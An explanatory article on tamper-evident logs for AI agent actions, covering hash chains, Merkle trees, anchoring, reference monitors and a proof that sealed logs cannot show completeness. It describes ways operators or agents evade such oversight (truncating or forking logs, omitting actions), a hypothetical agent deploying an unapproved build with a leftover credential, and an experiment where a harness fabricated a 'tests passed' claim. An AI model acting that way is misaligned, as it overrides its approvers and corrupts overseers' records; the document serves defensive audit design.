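# Tamper-evident logs of AI agent actions and the trusted verifier they depend on

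## What an agent's action log records and whom it asks us to trust

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act on files, networks or services. An action log records which tool the model called, with which arguments, who approved the call and what the tool returned. People read these logs to find the step where a task failed or to establish who authorised a change, and regulators increasingly expect them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, a duty that begins to apply in December 2027. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the article does not specify which records would be enough to settle a particular claim about an agent.

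A tamper-evident log uses cryptography to let readers detect whether an entry has been changed, removed or moved. This protection begins only once the entry exists. By then, several programs have handled the action, and each could have misreported it.

### One deployment, step by step

The example used throughout is a coding agent that can freely edit files in a workspace but needs approval to deploy, that is, to replace the version of a program that customers are using. The agent has fixed a fault in a billing service, and the model now emits a tool call to deploy build 214 to production. The tool call is only text, so it has not yet changed anything outside the model.

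The harness, the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls, sends the request to the trusted verifier, which sits on the execution path and checks actions against policy and approval before they take effect. The policy here requires a person's consent, so the verifier sends the request to the approval controller, which shows it to an engineer, stores her answer and signs it. The verifier then releases the request to the executor, which holds the deployment credentials. The executor calls the hosting platform, and the platform swaps the running version, which is the action's effect. Along the way, the recorder writes and seals log entries for the request, the decision and the result.

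| Component | Information it has | What it could falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its instructions and whatever it has read: files, test output, messages | Its own account, for instance that the tests passed |
| Harness | All traffic between the model and the tools | Tool calls and results, by dropping, changing or inventing them |
| Trusted verifier | The request, the policy and the approval | The verdict, by allowing what the policy forbids |
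| Approval controller | What it displayed and which account answered | An approval that nobody gave, or a display that differs from the request it signs |
| Executor | The command it sent and the platform's reply | The action, by deploying another build, or the result it reports |
| Recorder | Only what the other components send it | Any entry before sealing, including by leaving it out |

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose an architecture that separates planning, enforcement, effect and recordkeeping. Only the component that carries out effects may hold credentials for making lasting changes. Without this separation, they argue, the planner becomes the executor and nothing independent supports the record. They think the separation is more pressing for language models than for ordinary software, because a retrieved document or a tool's output can corrupt a model's behaviour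 without visibly changing the model. Unit tests and code review do not catch this, so the system has to contain harmful actions after the model proposes them and before they take effect.

Deployed software mostly does not separate the roles. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept an append-only log written by the same runtime. (A language model did the auditing from source code; a second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed.)

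A record can also be false without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves no record of either the reply or the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent's records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected an argument. They noticed only because their test environment kept a second record outside the harness.

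### Claimed, approved and happened

Here, an auditor is the person or program that checks the finished log. For the billing service, the auditor may want to know what the agent claimed (that it deployed a tested build, number 214), what the engineer approved, and which version the platform started. One log can hold entries on all three, and those entries can conflict.

In a case Zhao constructs, a firm's document agent emails attachments to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a grant for each such email. An authorization server issues the grant after a signed-in person approves the recipient and the attachment. The agent and the authorization server each keep their own log, and the mail gateway records each delivery. For one email, all three records agree, and the email met the policy. For a second email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway's record shows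 a delivery, but the server's complete log contains no grant, so the email was sent without the authorization the policy requires. Even when all three records agree, they don't show what the approver understood.

*Right to History* (2026), which describes a logging kernel for agents, rightly limits its claim for the log to attribution: who claimed what, when, and under what authorization. On that reading, a sealed "tests passed" entry shows only that someone made that claim, and an auditor needs the test runner's own output to check it.

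Readers of an agent's records easily confuse what the agent said with what other evidence supports. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to examine such records, quote the passages behind their answers and mark which passages rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of passages with that additional support by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

The auditor also differs from the trusted verifier, although some papers call both "the verifier". The trusted verifier checks a request before it takes effect and can refuse the deployment, but must decide using only the request and the state of the system at that moment. The auditor starts after build 214 is live, too late to stop it, but can compare a month of entries with records from elsewhere. A second auditor can also repeat the work and catch the first one's mistakes.

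### Tamper-proof, tamper-resistant, tamper-evident

"Tamper-proof" means that nobody can alter the log. Zhao lists this among the things that cannot be achieved even when an operator supplies every relevant record. A tamper-resistant log makes alteration harder, for example through file permissions or storage that refuses to overwrite old data. A tamper-evident log may sit on an ordinary disk where an administrator can delete any line, but it is designed so that the auditor's check will then fail. The check does not restore the deleted line. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for agents that use tools, aims for tamper evidence, meaning that no party can modify, delete or reorder entries without detection. It explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

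Detecting tampering is useful for a log because the auditor reads it after the fact. The trusted verifier needs more than detection, because if someone switches it off on Monday and the auditor finds out on Friday, Monday's deployment has already happened.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a digest with no recognisable relation to the old one. Logs rely above all on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than digests, but a generic search for one with a 256-bit digest takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts. A digest can therefore identify a whole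 file, and a log can link its entries in a hash chain by storing in each entry the digest of the one before. Because hashing uses no secret, anyone who can replace both a file and the digest stored beside it can make the two match again.

A message authentication code adds a secret key. The recorder computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the entry *m*, and anyone else who holds *k* can check the tag by recomputing it. An attacker without the key cannot feasibly produce a valid tag for a new entry, even after seeing many tagged ones. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the operator and the auditor share *k*, the auditor can conclude from a valid tag that one of them produced it, but a court that distrusts both can conclude very little.

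To make digital signatures, a signer uses a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures but not to create them. Rhodes and Kang make the usual security assumption that an attacker who obtains signatures on messages of its own choosing still cannot produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. This makes signatures suitable for receipts, which are signed statements that someone approved, executed or received a particular action. A valid signature ties certain bytes to a certain key but does not establish that the right party was using the key.

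Cryptography also does not test whether an entry was true when the recorder sealed it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by a harness called aider, then made the harness falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, but the chain verified in all 28 runs.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

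The requirements for a component like the trusted verifier are much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a legitimate user who writes a program to subvert the operating system. The report's answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what that user may do. It set three requirements for the mechanism:

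- The system must always invoke it.
- Nobody may be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson reasoned from the first requirement that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself meet the other two requirements. In the coding example, a nightly maintenance script with its own deployment credential would be such a program. Security engineers call the first requirement complete mediation. It also applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and it makes reusing earlier decisions risky. If the engineer withdraws her approval at noon, a verifier that reuses her approval from the morning is no longer checking whether she approves.

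Anderson tested the requirements on GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program called the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check did not always apply. Treating the operating system as the checker did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Several teams had already broken into the system.

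Recent designs for agents use the same concept. In *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system for tool calls, the agent proposes each call and a reference monitor checks it before execution. By default, the monitor uses a compact core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, also uses a verified policy engine. The paper contrasts this design with the many production harnesses in which a second language model reviews proposed commands. Such a reviewer may catch many problems, but it fits Anderson's third requirement poorly because nobody can yet analyse a large language model completely.

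Even a proven checker depends on things outside the proof. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the guarantee. A component is "trusted" if the guarantee relies on it, whether or not it is trustworthy. For *Agenra*, the base includes the compiler and runtime, the path that dispatches the calls, and any scanners and trusted transformations the policy uses. A compromised address directory can return the wrong recipient even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. The monitor also doesn't enforce requirements that nobody wrote into the policy. *Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where data enters and leaves the host. It can claim that the monitor is always invoked because an isolation layer gives the agent no other channel, so that layer is also part of the base.

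The size of the trusted base depends on the guarantee. Anyone relying on the coding agent's approvals has to trust the verifier, the approval controller, the executor, their keys and the operating system beneath them. Checking only whether old log entries have changed requires trusting much less. Neither guarantee should depend on trusting the model.

### Three adversaries

Security claims mean little until they name an opponent, and three recur in what follows.

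A mistaken or manipulated agent can propose any tool call in any order, make false statements and run whatever its workspace allows, but it has no special privileges and cannot read the other components' keys or memory. The attacker in *Agenra* manipulates the agent by planting instructions in documents, messages or tool results. The monitor must block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately, so the design is the same whether a bad deployment request comes from an error or from planted text.

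An attacker with administrator rights on the host can replace the verifier's program, copy signing keys from memory and edit the log on disk. Many designs exclude this attacker by assumption. *Right to History* treats its kernel code as trusted. Rhodes and Kang require the recorder's signing key to stay inside the trusted computing base, and they offer no guarantee once an attacker fully controls the sealing of the log. An attacker who has the signing key can sign false entries that look exactly like true ones.

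An operator can rewrite the record without breaking in, because it owns the machines, the keys and the backups. Its motive may arise only after the event, for example when build 214 turns out to have charged customers twice and the log shows no approval. Zhao models this case by treating the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, which writes its own records, may sign them and may leave actions out. Signatures alone give little protection, because the operator can rebuild the log from its first entry and sign it again. To expose the rewrite, an auditor needs evidence outside the operator's control, such as a digest of the earlier log that another party already holds.

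## How later changes to a log are detected

The recorder writes four entries as the coding agent deploys build 214:

- e₁: the agent requests the deployment of build 214.
- e₂: the trusted verifier finds that the policy requires approval.
- e₃: the engineer approves the request.
- e₄: the hosting platform reports that build 214 is running.

To link them in a hash chain, the recorder computes a digest for each entry from the entry itself and the digest before it:

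hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as 32 zero bytes. The recorder stores each digest beside its entry. The latest digest, h₄, is called the head digest. It commits to the whole log because it depends on e₄ and h₃, h₃ depends on e₃ and h₂, and so on back to e₁. An auditor checks the log by recomputing each digest in turn from h₀ and comparing it with the stored one.

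### Editing, deleting and reordering

If someone changes e₃ to name a different approver, the auditor's first two comparisons succeed and the third fails, because hashing h₂ with the altered entry does not give h₃. If the forger also replaces h₃ with the hash of h₂ and the altered entry, the third comparison succeeds but the fourth fails, because the recorder computed h₄ from the old h₃.

If someone deletes e₂ along with its digest, e₃ directly follows e₁. The auditor then computes H(h₁ ‖ e₃), but the recorder computed h₃ as H(h₂ ‖ e₃), so the second comparison fails. The same comparison fails for the same reason if someone swaps e₂ and e₃ to suggest that the engineer approved before the verifier asked her. To pass any of these checks without changing the later digests, the forger would need a second input with the same digest, which collision resistance rules out in practice.

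The recorder and the auditor must also turn an entry into the same bytes. Two programs can write the same JSON record with its fields in a different order or a number in a different form, and the digests will then differ even though nobody has tampered with the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids such false alarms by using deterministic CBOR, a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers.

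### Rewriting the file or cutting off its end

The forger who changed e₃ and h₃ can make the whole file consistent again by computing a new h₄ from the new h₃, which takes no secret. In a longer log, a program can recompute thousands of digests in well under a second. Bradford and Ray (2018), in *An Online Algorithm for Generating Fractal Hash Chains*, describe the same problem for digital evidence, where an attacker falsifies one input and generates the rest of the chain from there. Someone who has both chains cannot tell from them alone which is genuine.

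Removing entries from the end of the log is easier still, because any prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If the firm wants to hide that build 214 went live, it can delete e₄ and h₄. The remaining three entries pass every check because they are identical to the log before the recorder wrote e₄.

Keeping the head digest and the entry count somewhere else solves both problems. Suppose a customer holds the count 4 and the digest h₄. If the firm later produces only three entries, the auditor knows that at least one is missing. If it produces four or more but the fourth digest differs from the customer's, someone has rewritten the log. With the count, the auditor can tell which digest to compare with the customer's even after the log has grown to 900 entries. But the customer's copy doesn't protect entries 5 to 900, which the firm can still change without being detected until the customer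 receives a newer head digest.

BioFirewall screens genome-editing plans that AI agents propose and records its decisions in a hash chain. In the current release, the same administrator controls the log and the program that checks it. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) say that this administrator could drop the latest entries, or alter an old one and recompute the digests from that point on, and the chain alone would not reveal either change. The chain does reveal accidental damage and tampering by people without that access. The checking program can check the log against a head digest and an entry count supplied from outside. The software also has a hook for publishing the digest to a second party, but the release does not provide a store for it.

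BioFirewall can also compute the chain with a secret key, so that someone who can write to the storage but lacks the key cannot recompute the digests. This protects the log only while the attacker cannot get the key, and the program that writes the log needs constant access to it.

### Keys that change after every entry

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved part of this problem by giving each key a very short life. They consider a logging machine that an attacker might capture and a trusted machine that it contacts only now and then. At the start, both machines know a secret, A₀. The logging machine then handles each entry j in four steps:

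1. It encrypts the entry with a key that it derives from Aⱼ.
2. It extends a hash chain with the encrypted entry, which gives the chain value Yⱼ.
3. It computes an authentication tag, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
4. It computes the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

The trusted machine knows A₀, so it can work out every later secret and check every tag. An intruder who takes over the logging machine after entry *t* finds only Aₜ₊₁. Hash functions are one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to its input, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier secrets or make valid tags for altered entries. (An intruder who arrives just before the fourth step gets Aₜ as well, and can forge entry *t*.)

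Entries made before a compromise stay protected after it, a property cryptographers call forward integrity. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied it to access logs on machines that suffer break-ins. Their scheme changes the key at regular intervals instead of after each entry (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017, *EmLog*). An intruder can therefore forge entries from the current interval, and longer intervals leave more entries exposed.

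Entries made after the compromise get no protection. An intruder who takes over the billing service's logging machine on Wednesday cannot secretly alter Tuesday's approval, but on Thursday can write a correctly tagged approval for a deployment the engineer never saw. Schneier and Kelsey say no security measure can prevent this, because the compromised machine will write whatever the attacker wants.

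The intruder can also delete old entries. If they cut the log back to entry 40 and let the machine continue, the next entry requires A₄₁, which the machine has already erased. The trusted machine will detect the gap at its next contact. To finish a log, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases its last secret, so nobody can shorten the finished log and close it again at an earlier point. A log that stops without a closing entry is harder to judge, because the machine may have crashed or someone may have deleted the last hour of entries.

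Later designers used signatures to expose such missing endings and to let outsiders check a log without holding its secret. Shepherd and colleagues recount that Hartung broke some of these schemes, LogFAS and two variants of FssAgg, with attacks that recover the secret key and allow forgery.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for machines without a constant connection. They point out that a logging machine with a reliable connection can instead send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. A coding agent that calls a hosted model is online whenever it works, so it can usually use this simpler method. Evolving keys are still useful for entries waiting to be sent and for agents that run offline.

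Neither arrangement helps much against the operator. A firm that runs both machines knows A₀ and can rewrite the whole log with valid tags, so an outside auditor would have to trust the firm's second machine as much as its first.

### Merkle trees

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the party running the log cannot be trusted. This party builds the log, signs each new head digest and must prove on request that a particular entry is in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. A hash chain supports both proofs, but the auditor has to work through all the entries in between. They estimate that proving a randomly chosen entry is in a log of 80 million entries might take 800 MB of data with a classic hash chain. Their prototype, which arranges the entries in a tree, returned a 3 KB proof.

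The tree is a form of Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it and a single root hash covers everything. Laurie, Langley and Kasper used nearly the same tree in *Certificate Transparency* (2013) for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They credit Crosby and Wallach, whose design differs only in how it treats incomplete trees. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) formally replaced their specification, RFC 6962, but designers of agent logs still build on the older specification.

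RFC 6962 defines the root in two cases. For a single entry *d*, the root is H(0x00 ‖ *d*). For *n* entries, let *k* be the largest power of two smaller than *n*. The root is then

H(0x01 ‖ root of the first *k* entries ‖ root of the remaining *n* − *k* entries).

The byte 0x00 marks entries, and 0x01 marks inner nodes. Without these bytes, a forger could join two neighbouring hashes from inside the tree and present the result as an entry.

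For the four entries of the deployment, the recorder first computes a₁ = H(0x00 ‖ e₁) and likewise a₂, a₃ and a₄. It then combines them in pairs:

- p = H(0x01 ‖ a₁ ‖ a₂)
- q = H(0x01 ‖ a₃ ‖ a₄)
- r₄ = H(0x01 ‖ p ‖ q)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the log with a given root. For the engineer's approval, e₃, the proof consists of a₄ and p. The auditor hashes e₃ to get a₃, combines it with a₄ to get q, combines p with q, and checks that the result is r₄. The auditor does not need to see the other three entries, which is useful when they contain confidential material.

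A consistency proof shows that a newer log begins with the whole of an older one. Suppose a log grows from four entries to seven. The tree splits at four, the largest power of two below seven, so the new root is r₇ = H(0x01 ‖ r₄ ‖ s), where s is the root of entries 5 to 7. An auditor who kept r₄ needs only the hash s to check this. If the operator has altered e₃, the left half of the new tree no longer has the root r₄, and the operator cannot feasibly find an s that makes the auditor's result match the new root. Other sizes can take more hashes. To go from three entries to seven, the auditor rebuilds the old root from a₃ and p, then also uses a₄ and s to compute the new one.

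Proofs stay small as logs grow, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. A log of 10,000 entries needs 14 levels (2¹³ = 8,192 and 2¹⁴ = 16,384), so an inclusion proof needs at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* reports this size for its logging kernel, PunkGo. PunkGo still took about 19 milliseconds to produce a proof at 10,000 entries because it loaded every stored hash first, and a test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. According to the paper, this is a fault of the implementation that better loading would fix.

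These proofs protect a log only if somebody requests them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and they require whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting signed digest to auditors immediately. If an operator knows nobody will check a recent entry, it can alter that entry without risk of detection.

### Two histories for two auditors

An operator can also keep two logs. Both begin with e₁ and e₂, but in one the engineer approves build 214 and in the other she refuses it. The operator signs both roots, shows the first log to a customer's auditor and the second to an insurer's auditor, and keeps extending both. Each auditor receives valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither can discover the deception alone.

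Auditors can discover that an operator has shown them conflicting logs by comparing the signed roots they received. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator broke the rules, and its own signatures make this hard to deny. If the logs have different lengths, the auditors can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator cannot produce. Laurie and colleagues therefore want everyone who uses a log to exchange its signed roots, a practice they call gossip.

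Auditors may not know of each other, so some systems use witnesses. A witness is a third party that remembers the last root it accepted from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness asks for a proof that it is consistent with the old one and signs the new root only if the proof holds. If two auditors accept only roots signed by the same witness, the operator cannot show them separate histories without the witness's help. Requiring signatures from several independent witnesses makes it harder for the operator to get that help. Schneier and Kelsey proposed an early form of this, in which logging machines periodically record each other's current chain values in their own logs. An attacker who captures one machine also has to account for its chain values recorded on the others.

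A personal computer may have no second auditor. *Right to History* acknowledges that its protection against divergent histories works only if at least two independent parties compare roots or the roots are published externally. PunkGo can export signed roots for this purpose, but publishing them is left to future work.

Certificate Transparency also deals with an operator that accepts an entry and then drops it. When someone submits a certificate, the operator returns a signed promise to include it in the log within a fixed time. If the operator fails to supply an inclusion proof after that time, the signed promise is evidence against the operator. An executor could collect similar promises for its deployment entries, but this only covers entries that somebody submits.

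### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and a public blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. Each event in its log has eight fields. For the billing service, they would hold the following:

| Field | Content for the deployment of build 214 |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
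| Policy evaluation | The rules that applied, their verdicts and the policy version |
| Human approval | The engineer's identity, the prompt she saw and the time of her answer |
| Execution | The exact command that went to the hosting platform |
| Effects | The platform's reply and the change in the running version |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent retrieved, the tool outputs it used, and the environment (production) |
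| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, its tool wrappers and its add-on packages |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, if any, and with what authority |

The separate fields for intent and execution let an auditor check whether the command that ran matches what the model proposed. The paper recommends that, in production, the approval field hold a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. The design leaves out the model's written reasoning because its form varies between providers, who may also treat it as confidential or forbid customers from logging it.

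The hash chain and the trees cover a short record of each event, which includes a hash of the full content. The recorder encrypts the content itself and stores it elsewhere. It derives a separate key for each event, so the firm can show an auditor three events without revealing the other thousand. The keys for each batch of events all derive from a single batch key, so if a court compels the firm to hand over that key, the court can read the whole batch.

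The paper calls a batch an epoch and uses 100 events in its main tests. At the end of epoch *t*, the recorder builds a Merkle tree over the events, with root Mₜ, and computes the epoch root

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

For the first epoch, 32 zero bytes replace the earlier root. The epoch roots thus form their own hash chain, and deleting a whole epoch leaves a visible gap. The recorder then anchors Rₜ, which means storing it with a party or on a medium where the log's operator cannot change it. Here, the recorder uses the blockchain and stores only the 32-byte root and a pointer to the previous one. An auditor later recomputes the path from an event record up to Rₜ and compares the result with the anchored value.

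Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, who built the system, tested four kinds of tampering on a log of 10,000 artificial events. They attacked ten positions, including the last two, and switched on one protective layer at a time:

| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
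| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain's 90% means that it caught changes at nine of ten positions. It missed the change to the last event because each event stores the digest of the one before, and no later event had stored the last one's digest. The Merkle layer caught that change because the tree already held a hash of the original event. This assumes that the attacker leaves the tree's stored hashes alone. An attacker who can rewrite those too can rebuild the tree, and then only an anchored root or a copy on another machine will expose the change. The detection tests were single runs with fixed inputs, so the percentages mostly confirm that the software behaves as its design implies.

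The system adds little time or storage per event. Recording an event with all layers took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes on one Apple computer, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain JSON logging. The increase is therefore about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although the paper's summary presents the totals as the increase. At the end of each epoch, the prototype also prepared and signed a blockchain transaction, which took up to about 30 milliseconds. A production system could do this in the background. In a small check on 38 events from real coding runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

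The researchers also searched the logs after simulated incidents. A keyword search of the plain log for a particular guardrail check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a lookup by field returned only the correct one. That improvement comes from recording events in named fields and does not require cryptography.

### How many events an epoch leaves unanchored

An attacker who controls the host can rewrite any event that the recorder has not yet anchored. With 100-event epochs, the number of exposed events rises from zero just after an anchor to 100 just before the next, averaging about 50. The number can go higher if the blockchain is slow or unavailable, because the agent keeps working in the meantime.

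Smaller epochs reduce the exposure but need more anchors. The researchers made 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and measured the average computing charge. They then projected prices for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper network of the kind that processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. For 100,000 events, at one event per second, their projections are:

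| Events per epoch | Time between anchors | Number of anchors | Cost on the cheaper network | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 100 | $0.23 | $689 |

Network fees and the value of Ethereum's currency both fluctuate widely, which changes the prices but not the ratio between the rows.

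Real agents produce events at irregular intervals, not once per second. Suppose the coding agent deploys build 214 as the fortieth event of an epoch and then sits idle overnight. The deployment stays unanchored until another 60 events fill the epoch, perhaps late the next morning. A time limit on epochs or an extra anchor right after every deployment would shorten the delay. On the cheaper network, each extra anchor would cost about a quarter of a cent at the projected prices.

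An operator can also delay anchoring on purpose, so that it can still change the log once it knows whether build 214 works. Someone outside the firm therefore has to watch for late or missing anchors.

### Choosing where to anchor

Write-once storage is the oldest alternative to a blockchain for keeping a head digest. Unlike the others, it can also hold the entries themselves and prevent their deletion. Schneier and Kelsey mention recordable discs and paper printouts, and cite the astronomer Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a hash chain on write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits. It is weaker evidence for outsiders, since a firm that owns the storage can lose it or produce a substitute. Some products also enforce the write-once rule only in software on ordinary disks, which an insider with full access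 can bypass.

A timestamping authority receives a digest of the log, adds the time and signs both. A firm that gets a timestamp on Tuesday can later prove that its log existed in that form then, and it cannot backdate a different version after a dispute begins on Friday. The auditor has to trust the authority's clock and signing key. But the authority signs any digest it receives, so a firm can get timestamps for two versions of the log in advance and later show whichever one suits it.

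A transparency log, such as those Laurie and colleagues designed, makes this harder because anyone can look up which digests the firm has submitted. Witnesses or gossip protocols can verify that the log shows everyone the same history. The parties to a dispute must still have agreed beforehand on which transparency log counts.

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that a public blockchain is the only option it compares that needs no agreement on where to keep the digest. That is true of the medium, but an auditor still has to know which blockchain address belongs to the firm's recorder. The design has the firm publish the address separately, for example in a signed statement, because otherwise the firm could anchor two histories from two addresses. If two anchors from the same address claim the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The researchers did not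 test their system against timestamping or a transparency log, so their case for the blockchain rests on comparing whom people must trust under each option.

The billing service probably doesn't need a blockchain. The firm and its main customer already have a contract, and they can name an auditor in it to receive the head digest and entry count by email after every deployment. The paper acknowledges that timestamping or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler between parties with an agreed auditor. A blockchain is more useful when one company's agent passes a task to another's, the result causes harm, and the companies had never agreed whose records to believe.

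The parties also need to agree on who keeps copies of the entries. The auditor can use a 32-byte root to confirm that a surviving copy of the engineer's approval is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the approval from the root. If the firm deletes the only copy, the auditor can still prove that a log existed but cannot find out what it contained.

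## Why an intact log can still omit an action

A customer who holds the head digest and entry count can check that nobody has since changed the billing service's log, but cannot tell from this check whether the log lists every deployment.

In two hypothetical versions of the same afternoon, the agent deploys build 214 with the engineer's approval, and the recorder writes entries e₁ to e₄. In the first, the agent does nothing else. In the second, it also deploys build 215 without anyone's approval, using a credential somebody left in the workspace, and no component sends the recorder anything about it.

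The recorder seals the same four entries in both versions of the afternoon, so the digests h₁ to h₄ are identical and the signatures are equally valid. The customer also receives the same head digest and a count of 4, which is correct both times because a fifth entry never existed. Any program that reads only this material must therefore give the same answer for both versions, even though the claim that a person approved every production deployment is true of only one.

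### The argument and its premises

Zhao turns this comparison into a proof, using a simple model of an audit:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, can leave an action out of its own records, but it never records an action it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
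- A world is one possible history of the period, including all its records, that fits these assumptions.
- A rule reads certain records and returns one of three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose a claim is true in one world and false in another, but the rule that checks it receives the same records in both. The rule must then return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

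The corollary on coverage applies when every world could gain an action that breaks the policy without changing the independent records that the rule reads. Under that condition, a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict is wrong. If the claim is true, adding one forbidden action that the audited party omits would make it false and leave the records the same. As with the two afternoons, the rule would return the same verdict in both cases, so "supported" would be wrong in one of them.

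The corollary on integrity and completeness applies this to sealed logs. Under the same condition, signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the entries that the audited party submits cannot justify "supported", because they are the same whether or not an omitted action took place. This is also true of a digest anchored with an outsider, since it covers only what the audited party chose to submit.

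Some of these premises are more favorable to the auditor than real conditions are. A harness can record things that never happened, and Dai and colleagues made one do so. The impossibility result still holds, because its proof uses only the audited party's ability to omit actions. It also holds if independent writers make mistakes, since those would only make the auditor's task harder.

The argument depends on the corollary's condition that a forbidden action could have happened without leaving a trace in any independent record the auditor reads. This is possible if the auditor reads only the firm's log. It is not possible if every deployment must pass through a component that records it and that neither the agent nor its team controls, because an extra deployment would then produce an extra entry. An auditor who wants to rely on the log being complete therefore has to examine the system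 and its credentials to learn how actions reach production, since adding more cryptography to the log would not reveal this.

A sound rule may be too strict a standard, because real auditors accept some risk of error. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent made one extra deployment that afternoon. If the logging software accidentally loses one deployment in ten, the absence of an entry lowers that chance to about 1% (0.1 × 0.1 divided by 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9). But if whoever made the extra deployment would certainly have kept it out of the log, the chance stays at 10%. The absence of an entry can therefore be some evidence that nothing happened, but its strength depends on how likely an omission is, and the hash chain neither reduces nor measures that likelihood.

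### Refuting a claim takes less than supporting it

An auditor can refute the claim about approvals by finding one unapproved deployment. Zhao proves this for policies that require a grant (a recorded permission) for each action. If authenticated records show an action within the policy's scope, and a complete log of grants contains none that covers it, the claim must be false, no matter how many other actions are missing from the agent's log.

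Suppose the hosting platform's records show that the agent deployed build 215, and the approval controller's complete log has no approval for it. That is enough to refute the claim that every deployment in the period was approved. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every deployment in the period with an approval, and would also need evidence that the list of deployments was complete.

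Even the refutation requires one complete record, the log of approvals, because an approval missing from an incomplete log may still have been given. In Zhao's hypothetical case about a firm's document agent, the agent's entry for one email lists no approval, but the authorization server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The verdict on that email is "undecidable" because the approval may have existed. Zhao argues that it would be wrong to call the email a violation, and that the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failing.

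Here the proof depends on the audited party never inventing an action. If the only evidence for build 215 were an entry in the firm's own log, a faulty recorder could have produced that entry without any build taking place. A record of the build from the hosting platform removes that doubt.

### An experiment with 28 falsified records

Zhao supports the corollary with an experiment by Dai and colleagues. They made aider falsify its own record in 28 runs, and the hash chain over that record still verified every time. The experiment also compared the record with a log kept outside the harness, and this comparison is more informative than the falsification result.

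A small piece of added code intercepted the one function that writes the model's replies to the record. In the omission runs, it dropped the model's first reply. In the fabrication runs, it appended a closing paragraph saying the agent had rerun the failing test and the whole test suite, and everything had passed.

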